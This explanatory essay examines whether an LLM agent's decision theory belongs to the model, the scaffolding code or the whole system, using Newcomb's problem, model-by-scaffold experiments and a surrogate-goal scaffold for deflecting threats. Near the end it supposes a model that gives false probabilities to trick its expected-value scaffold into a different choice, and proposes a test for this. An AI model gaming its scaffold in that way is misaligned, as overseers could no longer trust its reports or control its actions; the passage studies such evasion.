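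Models can look more consistent if they state a probability just before they choose. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. In each reply, the model had to state its chance of success and then accept or decline the contract. A threshold on the stated chance predicted almost all the decisions. Because the models stated the chance first in the same reply, the result doesn't show that they would have made the same choices without stating it.

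The contracts also show that a computed choice isn't always better. All the models were overconfident but also risk-averse, so they turned down some contracts they thought they would probably complete. For example, a model that accepts a contract only when it estimates more than a 70% chance of completing it gives a $1 loss about 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 times the weight of a $1 gain. Code that maximises expected dollars would accept every contract above 50%. With overconfident forecasts, it would take on more contracts that fail and could easily earn less than the model does by itself.

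### What reasoning changes

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured the gap without asking the model for its beliefs. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, find its way through a maze with a key and a locked door. Small classifiers estimated the model's beliefs about the maze from its internal activations, and its moves showed roughly how much it valued each position. The gap is

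gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken)

and both values use the model's estimated beliefs. For the software update, a model that believes in an 85% chance of success and deploys anyway has a gap of 0 − (−6.5) = 6.5.

In the maze, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move before it could reason, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The classifiers located the model's position less accurately after reasoning, so a clearer picture of the maze doesn't explain the change. I would trust the direction of the change more than its size, because the inferred values predicted moves poorly. For positions outside the training data, they predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

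The maze experiment also shows how easily a scaffold could influence a choice without any selection rule. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct. If the model's probability for the move it eventually made was still below 70%, the added sentence always switched its preference to the suggested move. When that probability was above 95%, the sentence still switched the preference 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10% of cases. Code that adds hints, summaries or another model's opinion to the context can therefore change the decision before any code compares the options.

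### How much difference the code makes

Strong models show smaller gaps because their answers to different questions fit one underlying estimate and they make fewer mistakes in applying the stated payoffs. Weaker models also react more to wording. Smolin and Wilder asked for the same decision in three equivalent ways: as a threshold of 33%, as a missed case that is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet at two to one. Weak models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. The strongest model they tested for this showed almost no such difference.

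When costs are clearly stated, an expected-value formula in code will mostly repeat a strong model's own choices. For a small model that answers without reasoning, it may change a quarter to a half of the choices. If the model also has to supply the utilities, the formula may change many choices even for a strong model.

In the medical cases, P(s | a) and P(s | do(a)) were equal because the decision to diagnose a disease gave the model no new information about whether the patient had it. In Newcomb's problem they differ, so the code can compute two different choices from the same model. The choice is one box if the code uses P(s | a) and both boxes if it uses P(s | do(a)). If the model takes one box when asked directly, its choice will always differ from the second calculation, even if all its probabilities are right. This gap is a difference in decision theory, and it won't necessarily be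 smaller in a more capable model.

The comparison can therefore measure whether a model itself leans toward EDT or CDT. The assessor collects the model's direct choices and both kinds of probability, computes a choice from each kind, and checks which one the direct choice matches. If the two computed choices agree, the item can't separate EDT from CDT.

A model's leaning can vary, though, even under the same model name. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for probabilities several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Asking one question 20 times after the same reasoning would make a leaning look more stable than it is, so each measurement should have the model reason afresh. Training can shift choices too. The fine-tuned models in Yamin, Fernandes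 and colleagues' study improved unevenly across descriptions of the payoffs, so a new release might also change its leaning on some wordings of Newcomb's problem and not on others. The assessor should record the exact version and the reasoning setting.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

The other test runs every model in every scaffold, several times each. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give the formula for dividing up the results. Let y be the average score of model m in scaffold h on one run through all the tasks:

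y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

- μ is the average over everything.
- αₘ is how far the model's own average lies above or below μ.
- βₕ is the same for the scaffold.
- γₘₕ is the interaction, meaning whatever is special to this pairing of model and scaffold.
- ε is the difference between one run and the average for that pairing.

If every pairing has the same number of runs, the squares of these parts, summed over all runs, add up to the total variation:

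SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(scaffold) + SS(interaction) + SS(reruns)

Dividing each term by the total gives its share of the variation. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The scaffold and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter, and no scaffold was best for all models and tasks.

Other researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which part matters more. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. After allowing for how hard each benchmark was, the gap between the best and worst model was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap between the best and worst scaffold was only 0.087. That makes the model's range 5.2 times as wide. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, found that the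 variance from changing the scaffold was 7.8 times as large as the variance from changing the model. They ran three models on 100 software tasks, twice in each scaffold, with these average success rates:

| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The overall average is 58.1%. GLM-5.1 averages 0.1 points above that and the full scaffold 5.1 points above it, so without any interaction the two together would score 63.2%. They score 65.5%, which leaves 2.3 points for the interaction. Across all nine cells, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation in scores and the model for 3%. The remaining 9% is interaction, along with any rerun noise left in the averages.

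Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models that scored about the same on a coding leaderboard and three scaffolds that differed a lot. Their minimal scaffold doesn't retry after a failed tool call. Shi and colleagues did nearly the reverse, using models that ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6 and four scaffolds that were all working agent programs.

Suppose Zhang and colleagues' table included a fourth model that scored 30 points below the average of the other three in each scaffold. The model's share of the variation would rise from 3% to 90% and the scaffold's would fall from 88% to 9%, although the scaffolds would help the original three models exactly as much as before. A share of variation therefore describes the particular models and scaffolds in a study and doesn't measure how important models and scaffolds are in general.

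Both designs have other limits. Shi and colleagues ran each model only in one shared scaffold and in its own company's product, so their results don't show how Claude would do in OpenAI's Codex. Zhang and colleagues report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

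Rerunning the same system would show how seriously to take such gaps. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same system. Some pairings of model and scaffold showed larger effects. With one model, the scaffold OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others, and with another model it was 14 points ahead of one of them.

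All four studies measure whether an agent completes its task. Their scaffolds differ mainly in tools, memory and error handling, and very little in how the code chooses between candidate actions. Changing the selection rule could make a system take one box instead of two in Newcomb's problem without affecting its success on coding tasks.

### A crossed experiment on Newcomb's problem

The same design can measure choices instead of success. It needs two models with opposite leanings, because the model's share would be close to zero if the models were similar, whatever the code did. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time, and model A takes one box in 70% of direct runs and model B in 20%.

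Each model runs under three selection rules. In the first, the code executes the model's answer. In the second, it takes a majority vote over 25 answers. In the third, it asks the model for P(s | a), using the wording "You learn that the agent took only the opaque box", and executes the action with the highest expected value. The payoffs are in the prompt for the first two rules and in the code for the third. The description of the situation must be identical throughout, because the maze experiment shows that one added sentence can have a large effect.

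Every Newcomb item comes with two ordinary versions in which EDT and CDT agree. In one, a coin flip decides whether the opaque box is full, so taking both boxes is better. In the other, a machine waits until the choice is made, then fills the opaque box if it was the only one chosen and leaves it empty otherwise, with 90% accuracy. Because the choice causes the contents, both theories recommend taking only the opaque box. These controls are needed because a model may have learned the phrase "take only one box" without the reasoning behind it.

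| Situation | System follows EDT | System follows CDT | System just prefers one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made before the choice | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Coin flip | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Box filled after the choice | One box | One box | One box |

Models' training data includes a lot of writing about Newcomb's problem, so many test items should look like ordinary work. The task of ordering the dishwasher part can serve as one. If other households' agents are copies of this one and may all order from the small seller, EDT recommends the large retailer and CDT recommends the small seller. In one control, the small seller has plenty of stock, and both theories recommend it. In the other, the agent already knows that the other households have ordered from the small seller, and both theories recommend the retailer.

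Each combination of model, rule and item type gets 200 decisions, from 40 items run five times each. The experiment takes 33,600 model calls, most of them for the vote. A smaller version might miss modest effects. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a real difference of a dozen points between two scaffolds shows up only about half the time.

### Reading the results

The following results are invented to show how an assessor could read them. Each figure is the share of decisions in which the system took one box, or the equivalent action in a disguised item.

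| Model and rule | Newcomb | Coin flip | Filled after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct answer | 70% | 8% | 94% |
| A, vote of 25 | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| A, expected value in code | 96% | 5% | 97% |
| B, direct answer | 20% | 4% | 95% |
| B, vote of 25 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B, expected value in code | 92% | 60% | 93% |

For the Newcomb column, the formula attributes about 42% of the variation to the model, 32% to the selection rule, 24% to the interaction and 1% to reruns. The effect of each rule on the difference between the models is more useful to an assessor than these shares. Voting increases that difference from 50 points to 98 because it makes each model's usual choice nearly certain, while the expected-value code reduces it to 4 points. The assessor should therefore examine the model's leaning if the system votes, and the wording of the forecast prompt if it computes expected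 value.

With expected value in code, model B takes one box 92% of the time in Newcomb's problem, which looks like EDT. But it also takes one box 60% of the time in a control where a coin flip determines whether the box is filled, and neither theory recommends that. If the logs show that B repeats the 90% figure from similar problems without accounting for the coin, the assessor should correct the forecast prompt and rerun the experiment before naming a theory. If the one-boxing rate then falls to near zero in the control and stays high in Newcomb's problem, EDT is a reasonable description of that system on these items.

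Averages over items can also be misleading. The figure of 98% for model A's vote is based on A taking one box about 70% of the time on every item. If A instead always takes one box on 28 of the 40 items and never on the other 12, its average is 70% with or without a vote. The assessor should record a rate for each item. Such a pattern may mean that the model follows different theories in different kinds of situation, or that it reacts to some detail of the wording.

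Another run tests whether the forecast prompt controls the choice. The assessor replaces "You learn that the agent took only the opaque box" with the sentence about a device that acted after the prediction and without the predictor's knowledge, and changes nothing else. If both models now take two boxes in Newcomb's problem but still take one when the machine fills the box afterwards, the supposition in the prompt controls the choice. If A still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, it is probably ignoring the device and using a supposition determined by its weights, regardless of the prompt.

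These items don't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory, but the smoking case can. Its prompt has to leave out any craving the agent could notice, or the tickle defence may lead EDT to recommend smoking too.

For a best-of-N system, the assessor can also use a different model in each role. Suppose the code takes ten samples, the two models propose one-boxing at the rates above, and each model as scorer always gives its own preferred action the higher score. Model A prefers one box and model B prefers two. The chance that the system takes one box is then:

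| | A as scorer | B as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A as proposer | over 99.9% | 3% |
| B as proposer | 89% | under 0.001% |

Swapping the scorer changes the result by at least 89 points, and swapping the proposer changes it by at most 11. Real figures may differ from these because a scorer reads the whole proposal, not only the action. For example, if a system with B as proposer and A as scorer takes one box in only 50% of runs, A may be giving high scores to B's proposals to take both boxes because they are better argued. The assessor can check this by having A score the same proposals with the arguments removed.

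## Putting a disposition in code, in the prompt or in the weights

A designer can give a language model a disposition (a settled way of responding to one kind of situation) through a prompt, through fine-tuning (further training on examples) or through scaffolding code. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compares all three methods, using the same disposition for responding to threats. An agent can have this disposition whether it follows EDT or CDT.

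### A goal that deflects threats

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. A competitor, Alice, tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on negative ads about him. If the agent refuses and Alice goes ahead, she has wasted $100 and Bob's business suffers.

Bob can prepare for this by telling his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing. The added aim is called a surrogate goal. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares it to a honeypot.

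Suppose the agent gives in to 40% of such threats, Alice carries out every threat it refuses, and the ads would cost Bob $500. Each threat of ads then costs Bob an average of 0.6 × $500 = $300, on top of what he loses when the agent gives in. A threat to burn money does no such damage, and Alice is no worse off making it, because she still gets her way 40% of the time and pays $100 when she doesn't.

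The agent has to give in to threats of burning money as often as it would have given in to threats about ads. If it gave in less often, Alice would go back to making threats about ads, and if it gave in more often, she could get more out of Bob than before. The instruction therefore can't be a fixed rule such as "refuse", because the right response depends on what the same model would have done about the ads. Alice also has to believe that the agent works this way.

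The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, notes in its 2026 agenda that for this an agent only has to be equally likely to concede to both kinds of threat, and doesn't need new preferences in general. An agent that disliked burning money in every situation might spend Bob's money campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes.

### Detect, translate, respond

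The scaffold that Oesterheld and colleagues built uses up to three model calls. In the notation of the purchasing agent, it looks like this:

```
1  if ask(DETECT, scenario) == "DETECTED":
2      scenario = ask(TRANSLATE, scenario)
3  return ask(RESPOND, scenario)
```

The model uses the DETECT prompt to check whether someone is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it uses the TRANSLATE prompt to rewrite the text, replacing that threat with an ordinary one of equal cost to the threatener. RESPOND is the prompt the model would have received without the scaffold, and it doesn't mention surrogate goals.

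Each call starts a new conversation, so the model that responds is given only a threat to run ads. If it had done all three steps in one conversation, its context would have shown that the real threat was harmless to Bob, and it might have refused more often. An explanation of surrogate goals in the context could also have made it answer more like a game theory text.

If detection and translation are both right, line 3 receives the same input as if Alice had threatened ads. The separation therefore guarantees the same chance of giving in, whatever the model's reasons are. The guarantee no longer holds if either step fails. For example, if DETECT misses 10% of the threats to burn money, and the model ignores those because they don't hurt Bob, the agent gives in to only 0.9 × 40% = 36% of all threats to burn money. Alice then does slightly better by threatening ads.

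For the prompting method, the researchers put an explanation of surrogate goals, with examples of which threats count, before the usual instructions. For fine-tuning, they trained a model to respond to threats to burn money as it had responded to the matching ordinary threats. A perfect version of the scaffold would return the same answers, so the training is meant to copy the scaffold's rule into the weights.

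### The tests

The main dataset has 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and people reviewed twice. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost the company. In a third version, it makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, and the agent should ignore it.

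The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario. Let p be the chance that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and q the chance that the modified system gives in to the surrogate threat. They measured the average of (q − p)² across scenarios, where zero is a perfect match.

Sampling makes this harder to estimate. If p and q are both exactly 50%, two sets of 20 samples will usually still differ by chance, and the squared difference averages 0.025. That looks like a real gap of 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the part that chance explains. With observed shares x and y from n samples each, the estimate for a scenario is

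(x − y)² − x(1 − x) / (n − 1) − y(1 − y) / (n − 1)

If the model gives in 10 times out of 20 to one threat and 12 times out of 20 to the other, the estimated squared difference is 0.01 − 0.013 − 0.013 = −0.016. A true squared difference can't be negative, but the estimates are right on average, so the researchers could average them over all the scenarios.

They also checked for side effects. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat, for example because of a bush fire, and measured whether the agent became keener to save the money. They ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. They also asked the models whether they agreed with statements about attitudes such as a desire for power, and kept only the 197 statements that every system answered properly. The experiment came closest to testing decision theory with the seventeen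 statements about acausal cooperation (cooperating with agents one can't influence) and the three about cooperating with copies of oneself.

### What worked

| | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change when money might burn without a threat | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with reasoning | Much the worst | A little over 5 points | Large drops for some models |
| Three-step scaffold | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model | Little or no change |
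| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or no change |

The scaffold's side effects are small because of its design. When DETECT finds no surrogate threat, the model gets the original text and prompt, so only a false alarm can change its answer. The scaffold also left the models' agreement with the attitude statements unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights that the model uses for every task, although it did limited damage here.

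The effects of the simple prompt were hard to predict. With it, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests, apparently because it refused to answer more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up. But GPT-4 refused far more often to say whether it agreed with the attitude statements.

The comparison may be a little unfair to prompting. The usual instructions forbid the model from ever giving in to a threat that doesn't harm the user, but the surrogate goal requires it to give in to such a threat. The model is told that the added prompt takes precedence, but it still has to reconcile two conflicting instructions. The scaffold avoids this conflict because the responding model never sees the harmless threat.

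The scaffold failed badly with GPT-3.5 because the model often refused to translate, leaving usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The paper doesn't explain the refusals, but the translation step replaces a harmless threat with a harmful one, which safety training may discourage. The 55 could also be the milder scenarios, so results on them are weak evidence about the other 46. An experimenter can exclude those 46, but a deployed agent would still have to respond to Alice's threat when the model refused to translate it.

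GPT-3.5 was also the only model that the researchers fine-tuned, so no single model provides a full comparison between end-to-end fine-tuning and the basic scaffold. The small gap between them in the table isn't a reason to prefer fine-tuning. The evidence that both outperform prompting is stronger.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might rank the methods differently. Prompting has the most room to improve because it depends most on the model's understanding. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) includes work on whether models make commitments that would rule out schemes like this, but no repetition of the experiment. The Center's researchers report in its agenda that they found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about such schemes, even with a lot of explanation. That is some reason to doubt that a better model alone would make prompting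 work.

### The code changed the problem, and the model made the choice

The scaffold contains no probabilities, utilities or `max`. It changes the text that describes the problem, and the model then decides by whatever method it would have used anyway. RESPOND does include an instruction to maximise expected utility, but the instruction doesn't specify which kind of supposition to use, so it fits both EDT and CDT.

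Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $150, and Alice threatens to run ads that would cost him $500 if he stays. Once she has made the threat, giving in is cheaper, so EDT and CDT both recommend it, unless the choice is evidence about something else. Now suppose Alice can predict how an agent would respond, and threatens 80% of agents that would give in and 10% of those that would refuse. A policy of giving in then costs $120 on average (0.8 × $150), and a policy of refusing costs $50 (0.1 × $500). A model that evaluates policies might refuse, while one that evaluates single actions gives in. With the scaffold, each model responds to a threat to burn money the same way it responds to the threat of ads. The experiment therefore shows that code can add a disposition without determining which decision theory the system follows. DiGiovanni also treats these as separate commitments in *A high-level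 model of AI bargaining*, in which an agent could hand its decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, or to one trained to follow a particular decision theory.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the same idea. It studies agreements to replace a game with another that has the same structure but better outcomes. In one example, two players can each dare or swerve, and both get −9 if both dare. In the replacement game, every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the −9 becomes −2 and a player's best result stays at 5. Every outcome is at least as good for both players as before.

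If a player's beliefs about the other player carry over to the new game, every action's expected utility changes by the same formula, whether the player uses P(s | a) or P(s | do(a)). The ranking of the actions stays the same, so this kind of replacement favours neither theory.

Other ways of rewriting a problem would not be neutral. A designer could use the same three lines to detect Newcomb's problem and translate it into a version where a machine fills the opaque box after the choice. Even a model that follows CDT takes one box in that version. The code would return "one box" as the answer to the original problem, so the system would choose as EDT recommends although the model still reasons as CDT does. In an inventory of that system, the supposition would belong under TRANSLATE. Oesterheld and colleagues didn't test such a translation, and their success with threats doesn't show that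 a model would do it reliably. If DETECT mistook the coin-flip control for Newcomb's problem, the system would take one box and needlessly lose $1,000.

### Choosing a place for a rule

Code is the easiest of the three to inspect. The scaffold's logs show whether DETECT fired, what TRANSLATE produced and what the model then output, so the researchers could see that GPT-3.5 was failing at translation. If a fine-tuned model mistakes one kind of threat for another, the only sign may be a different answer. Code is also easy to change. If Bob wants to count destroyed gold as well as burnt banknotes, he can edit the two prompts, whereas a fine-tuned model needs new examples and another training run.

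Bob can also show the code to Alice. This helps because a surrogate goal works only if she believes it is real. The Center's agenda mentions subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. DiGiovanni lists scaffolding, fine-tuning and tools for examining a model's internals among the ways to make commitments checkable. In the scaffolding example, the code keeps an agent's demands separate from a wrapper that applies if bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes such wrappers. Each side's default program chooses as before, and when the choices clash, the wrappers replace the result with one that is better for both.

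But code that is easy to change is also a weak commitment. Bob could delete lines 1 and 2 as soon as Alice has read them, so she needs proof that the program she read is the one running. Even with that proof, she can't tell from the code how often the model in line 1 recognises a surrogate threat.

That uncertainty matters because the scaffold depends on every call. If Alice expects the agent to give in to 36% of threats to burn money and 40% of threats of ads, she has a reason to threaten ads instead. The Center suggests compensating her with a slightly better rate. For example, the agent could respond to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat of $115 worth of ads. Bob can also strengthen the weak step. Oesterheld and colleagues tried a version of the scaffold with a model fine-tuned only for translation, and it too did better than the simple prompt.

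Fallbacks need checking as well. TRANSLATE tells a model that can't do the task to return the original text unchanged. Line 3 would then receive the threat to burn money, which the model would probably ignore. Nothing in the output would show that the scaffold had failed, so the program should raise an alarm if TRANSLATE returns the text unchanged.

The categories in code can be too rigid. DETECT counts only banknotes that belong to the threatener. If Alice threatens to send $100 to an abandoned account, she wastes just as much money, but the agent treats this as pointless and ignores it. Translation also needs a clear counterpart for each threat, and Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides often don't know how attractive each threat is to the threatener. Responses can lack a counterpart too. An agent might answer negative ads with positive ones,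 but that response has no obvious equivalent when someone burns money. The experiment avoided this problem by letting the agent only give in or refuse.

Fine-tuning is a better choice if the model will run in many different scaffolds, or if detection on every input would be too slow. It may also suit cases where nobody can state the categories well enough for a prompt, though someone still has to supply examples of the right behaviour. Where possible, it is better to train on the model's own answers, because these worked better than answers from the stronger GPT-4. A prompt takes the least effort, but the results for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 show that it needs testing on the exact model that will use it.

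A rule in code applies only while that code is running. If Bob moves the same model to a new harness and forgets to copy these three lines, the model will go back to ignoring threats to burn money, and no error message will appear. He should keep a set of paired threats as a regression test and rerun it whenever the model, a prompt or the harness changes.

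## Whether the decision theory belongs to the model, the code or the whole system

Bob's surrogate goal disappears when he moves his model to a harness without the three lines of code, so it makes sense to say the goal belonged to the whole system. It is harder to say what a decision theory belongs to, because a decision theory connects beliefs and goals to actions, and philosophers disagree about what it takes for anything to have beliefs and goals.

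Two systems are enough to compare the main answers. Both face Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and both take one box.

The calculator is an expected-value scaffold. In Newcomb's problem, its code prompts a model for P(s | a) with the wording "You learn that the agent took only the opaque box". The model gives a 0.9 probability that the opaque box contains the million if the agent takes one box, and 0.1 if it takes both. The code computes expected values of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so it takes one box. But when someone asks the same model directly what to do, it chooses both boxes, reasoning that the choice can't change what the opaque box contains.

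The other system, the loop, only carries out its model's output. The model calculates the same two figures in its reasoning and then gives one box as its answer.

### Judging the whole system by its choices

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. On this view, the system's internal structure doesn't matter directly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies a pragmatic version to language models, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict the system's behaviour.

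This kind of explanation extends easily to decision theories. The whole system follows the theory that, together with plausible beliefs and goals, best explains its choices. On this view, the calculator and the loop both follow EDT in Newcomb's problem, wherever the arithmetic is done. This view suits anyone who deals with the system from outside, including the predictor.

Most choices can't be used to tell whether a system follows EDT or CDT, because the two theories agree whenever an action is evidence only for what it causes. A log of 10,000 ordinary purchases may contain nothing that favours either theory. Even Newcomb's problem rules out fewer theories than it seems to. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* distinguishes six theories by two questions. The first is whether the agent conditions on its choice, intervenes on it in an ordinary causal model, or intervenes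 on it in a "logical" model where all copies of its program change together. The second is whether the agent is "updateful", evaluating an action in light of what it has observed, or "updateless", picking the best decision rule without using the observation.

The paper applies the six theories to Newcomb's problem, a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In the transparent version, the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million.

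| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, updateful functional theory | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT, functional decision theory | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |

Five of the six theories take one box in the standard problem, so taking one box rules out only ordinary CDT. In the transparent version, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents that would take both boxes on seeing the million average $11,000, while agents that would leave the $1,000 average about $990,000. Even with all three problems together, two pairs of theories remain tied.

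Interpretationists face a further difficulty because they infer beliefs from the same choices. Suppose the loop's model misread the problem and assumed that a machine fills the opaque box after the choice. CDT would then give $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, as EDT does with the correct belief. An assessor could ask the model when the box was filled, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that a model's beliefs easily change with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The answer may therefore not reflect what the model assumed when it chose. Control items, such as the version in which a coin flip decides the contents, are better evidence.

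Dennett added a condition to avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs. Talk of beliefs has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Treating the calculator as an artefact explains it very well, because anyone with the formula and the two forecasts can predict its choice exactly. It therefore seems odd to explain that choice without them.

### Judging by the procedure

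Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a decision theory's formula can be used as a constraint that rational choices satisfy, as advice about how to construct hypotheticals, or as a step-by-step procedure. Someone who judges a system only by its choices is using the formula as a constraint. If we use the formula as a procedure, a system follows EDT only when some part of the system computes a conditional expectation for each action and the results determine what the system does.

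Representationalists make a similar demand of beliefs, which they hold to be internal representations with the right content and causal powers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some language agents meet this standard. Their main example is a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, where each inhabitant has a file of English sentences recording what it has observed and what it wants. One file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and that inhabitant invited everyone in town. The sentences can be true or false, and they affect behaviour only because the program specifies how the model uses them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore attribute the beliefs and desires to the whole agent, including the code.

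By this standard the calculator clearly follows a procedure. The code stores 0.9 in a variable, multiplies it by a million, and uses the product to determine the choice.

The loop is a less certain case because its model may have chosen one box first and written the arithmetic afterwards. To check, an assessor can stop the model partway through, change both probabilities to 0.5, and let it continue. If it now takes both boxes, the arithmetic probably affects its choice. The assessor should also try a neutral edit for comparison, since the maze experiment showed how much an inserted sentence can influence a model.

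The calculator raises a different problem, because no single component contains EDT. The formula and `max` are in the code, the wording of the supposition is in the prompt, and the probabilities come from the weights.

This seems less serious once we ask which part distinguishes one decision theory from another. The forum post *what is a decision theory as a mathematical object* describes a decision theory as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over the resulting states of the world. The maximising comes afterwards and is the same for every theory. The forecast prompt therefore determines the calculator's theory, because it specifies how the world is assumed to vary with the action, as long as the model answers the question in the prompt. If the prompt just says "if" without specifying how to interpret it, the model's weights determine the interpretation.

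The post adds that EDT needs plain probabilities as input, CDT needs a causal model, and functional decision theory needs a logical model. So if the calculator took its probabilities from a table of past choices and results, a programmer couldn't convert it from EDT to CDT just by editing a prompt.

Looking at the procedure can also distinguish between theories that fit the same choices. EDT and the updateful functional theory recommend the same actions in all three problems above, but the calculator is prompted to work out what follows from learning the action, which is how EDT evaluates actions.

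### Treating the code as part of the model's surroundings

Perhaps only the model decides anything, and the code is part of its environment, like a form that a clerk has to fill in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make an argument that could support this view, although they use it for another purpose. A marionette might behave in complex ways, but we don't credit it with beliefs, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain the movement. They suggest the same is true of companies. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers while thinking about what Microsoft is doing.

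In the loop, the model reasons about which boxes the agent should take, and the code carries out the conclusion. If the model has anything like beliefs and goals, it seems natural to attribute the decision theory to the model.

The calculator doesn't fit the comparison. Its model only estimates what the box contains, supposing that the agent has taken a given action. It never recommends taking one box, and if asked, it recommends taking both. Someone who labelled the calculator "CDT" because of its model would predict that it takes both boxes and be wrong every time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that a language model without a surrounding agent has desires stable enough to count as an agent.

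The model's own leaning still matters, because it would reappear if someone deleted the formula, and it might affect the calculator even with the formula in place. Suppose the model can tell that its forecasts go into an expected-value formula, and it answers 0.5 to both questions to make the agent take both boxes. The code then computes $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two, so the calculator takes both, although its code and prompts still specify EDT. *Scaffolded LLMs* describes a related class of systems, which it calls dangerous. They act as agents but bypass the scaffold meant to make them agents, or use it in unintended ways. The model-only view would be right for such systems.

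### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of an agent that can help to detect whether the decision theory belongs to the model, the code or the whole system. Under this definition, a system is an agent if it would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but it slips and ends up on the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters make the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse learns of the change, it goes left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

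The paper also covers agents whose actions a human can override. The agent makes a decision, but only the action that results after any override affects the world. Kenton and colleagues still count the original decision as the agent's, and they expect a good agent to account for how the override works. This is close to the model-only view, with scaffolding code overriding the model instead of a human.

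It also suggests an experiment on the calculator, in which the assessor tells the model that the code will now execute the action with the lowest total instead of the highest. An honest forecaster should give the same probabilities as before. A model that was answering 0.5 to make the code take two boxes no longer needs to, because honest forecasts give two boxes the lowest total, $101,000. If the forecasts change with the selection rule, the model is using them to choose the action.

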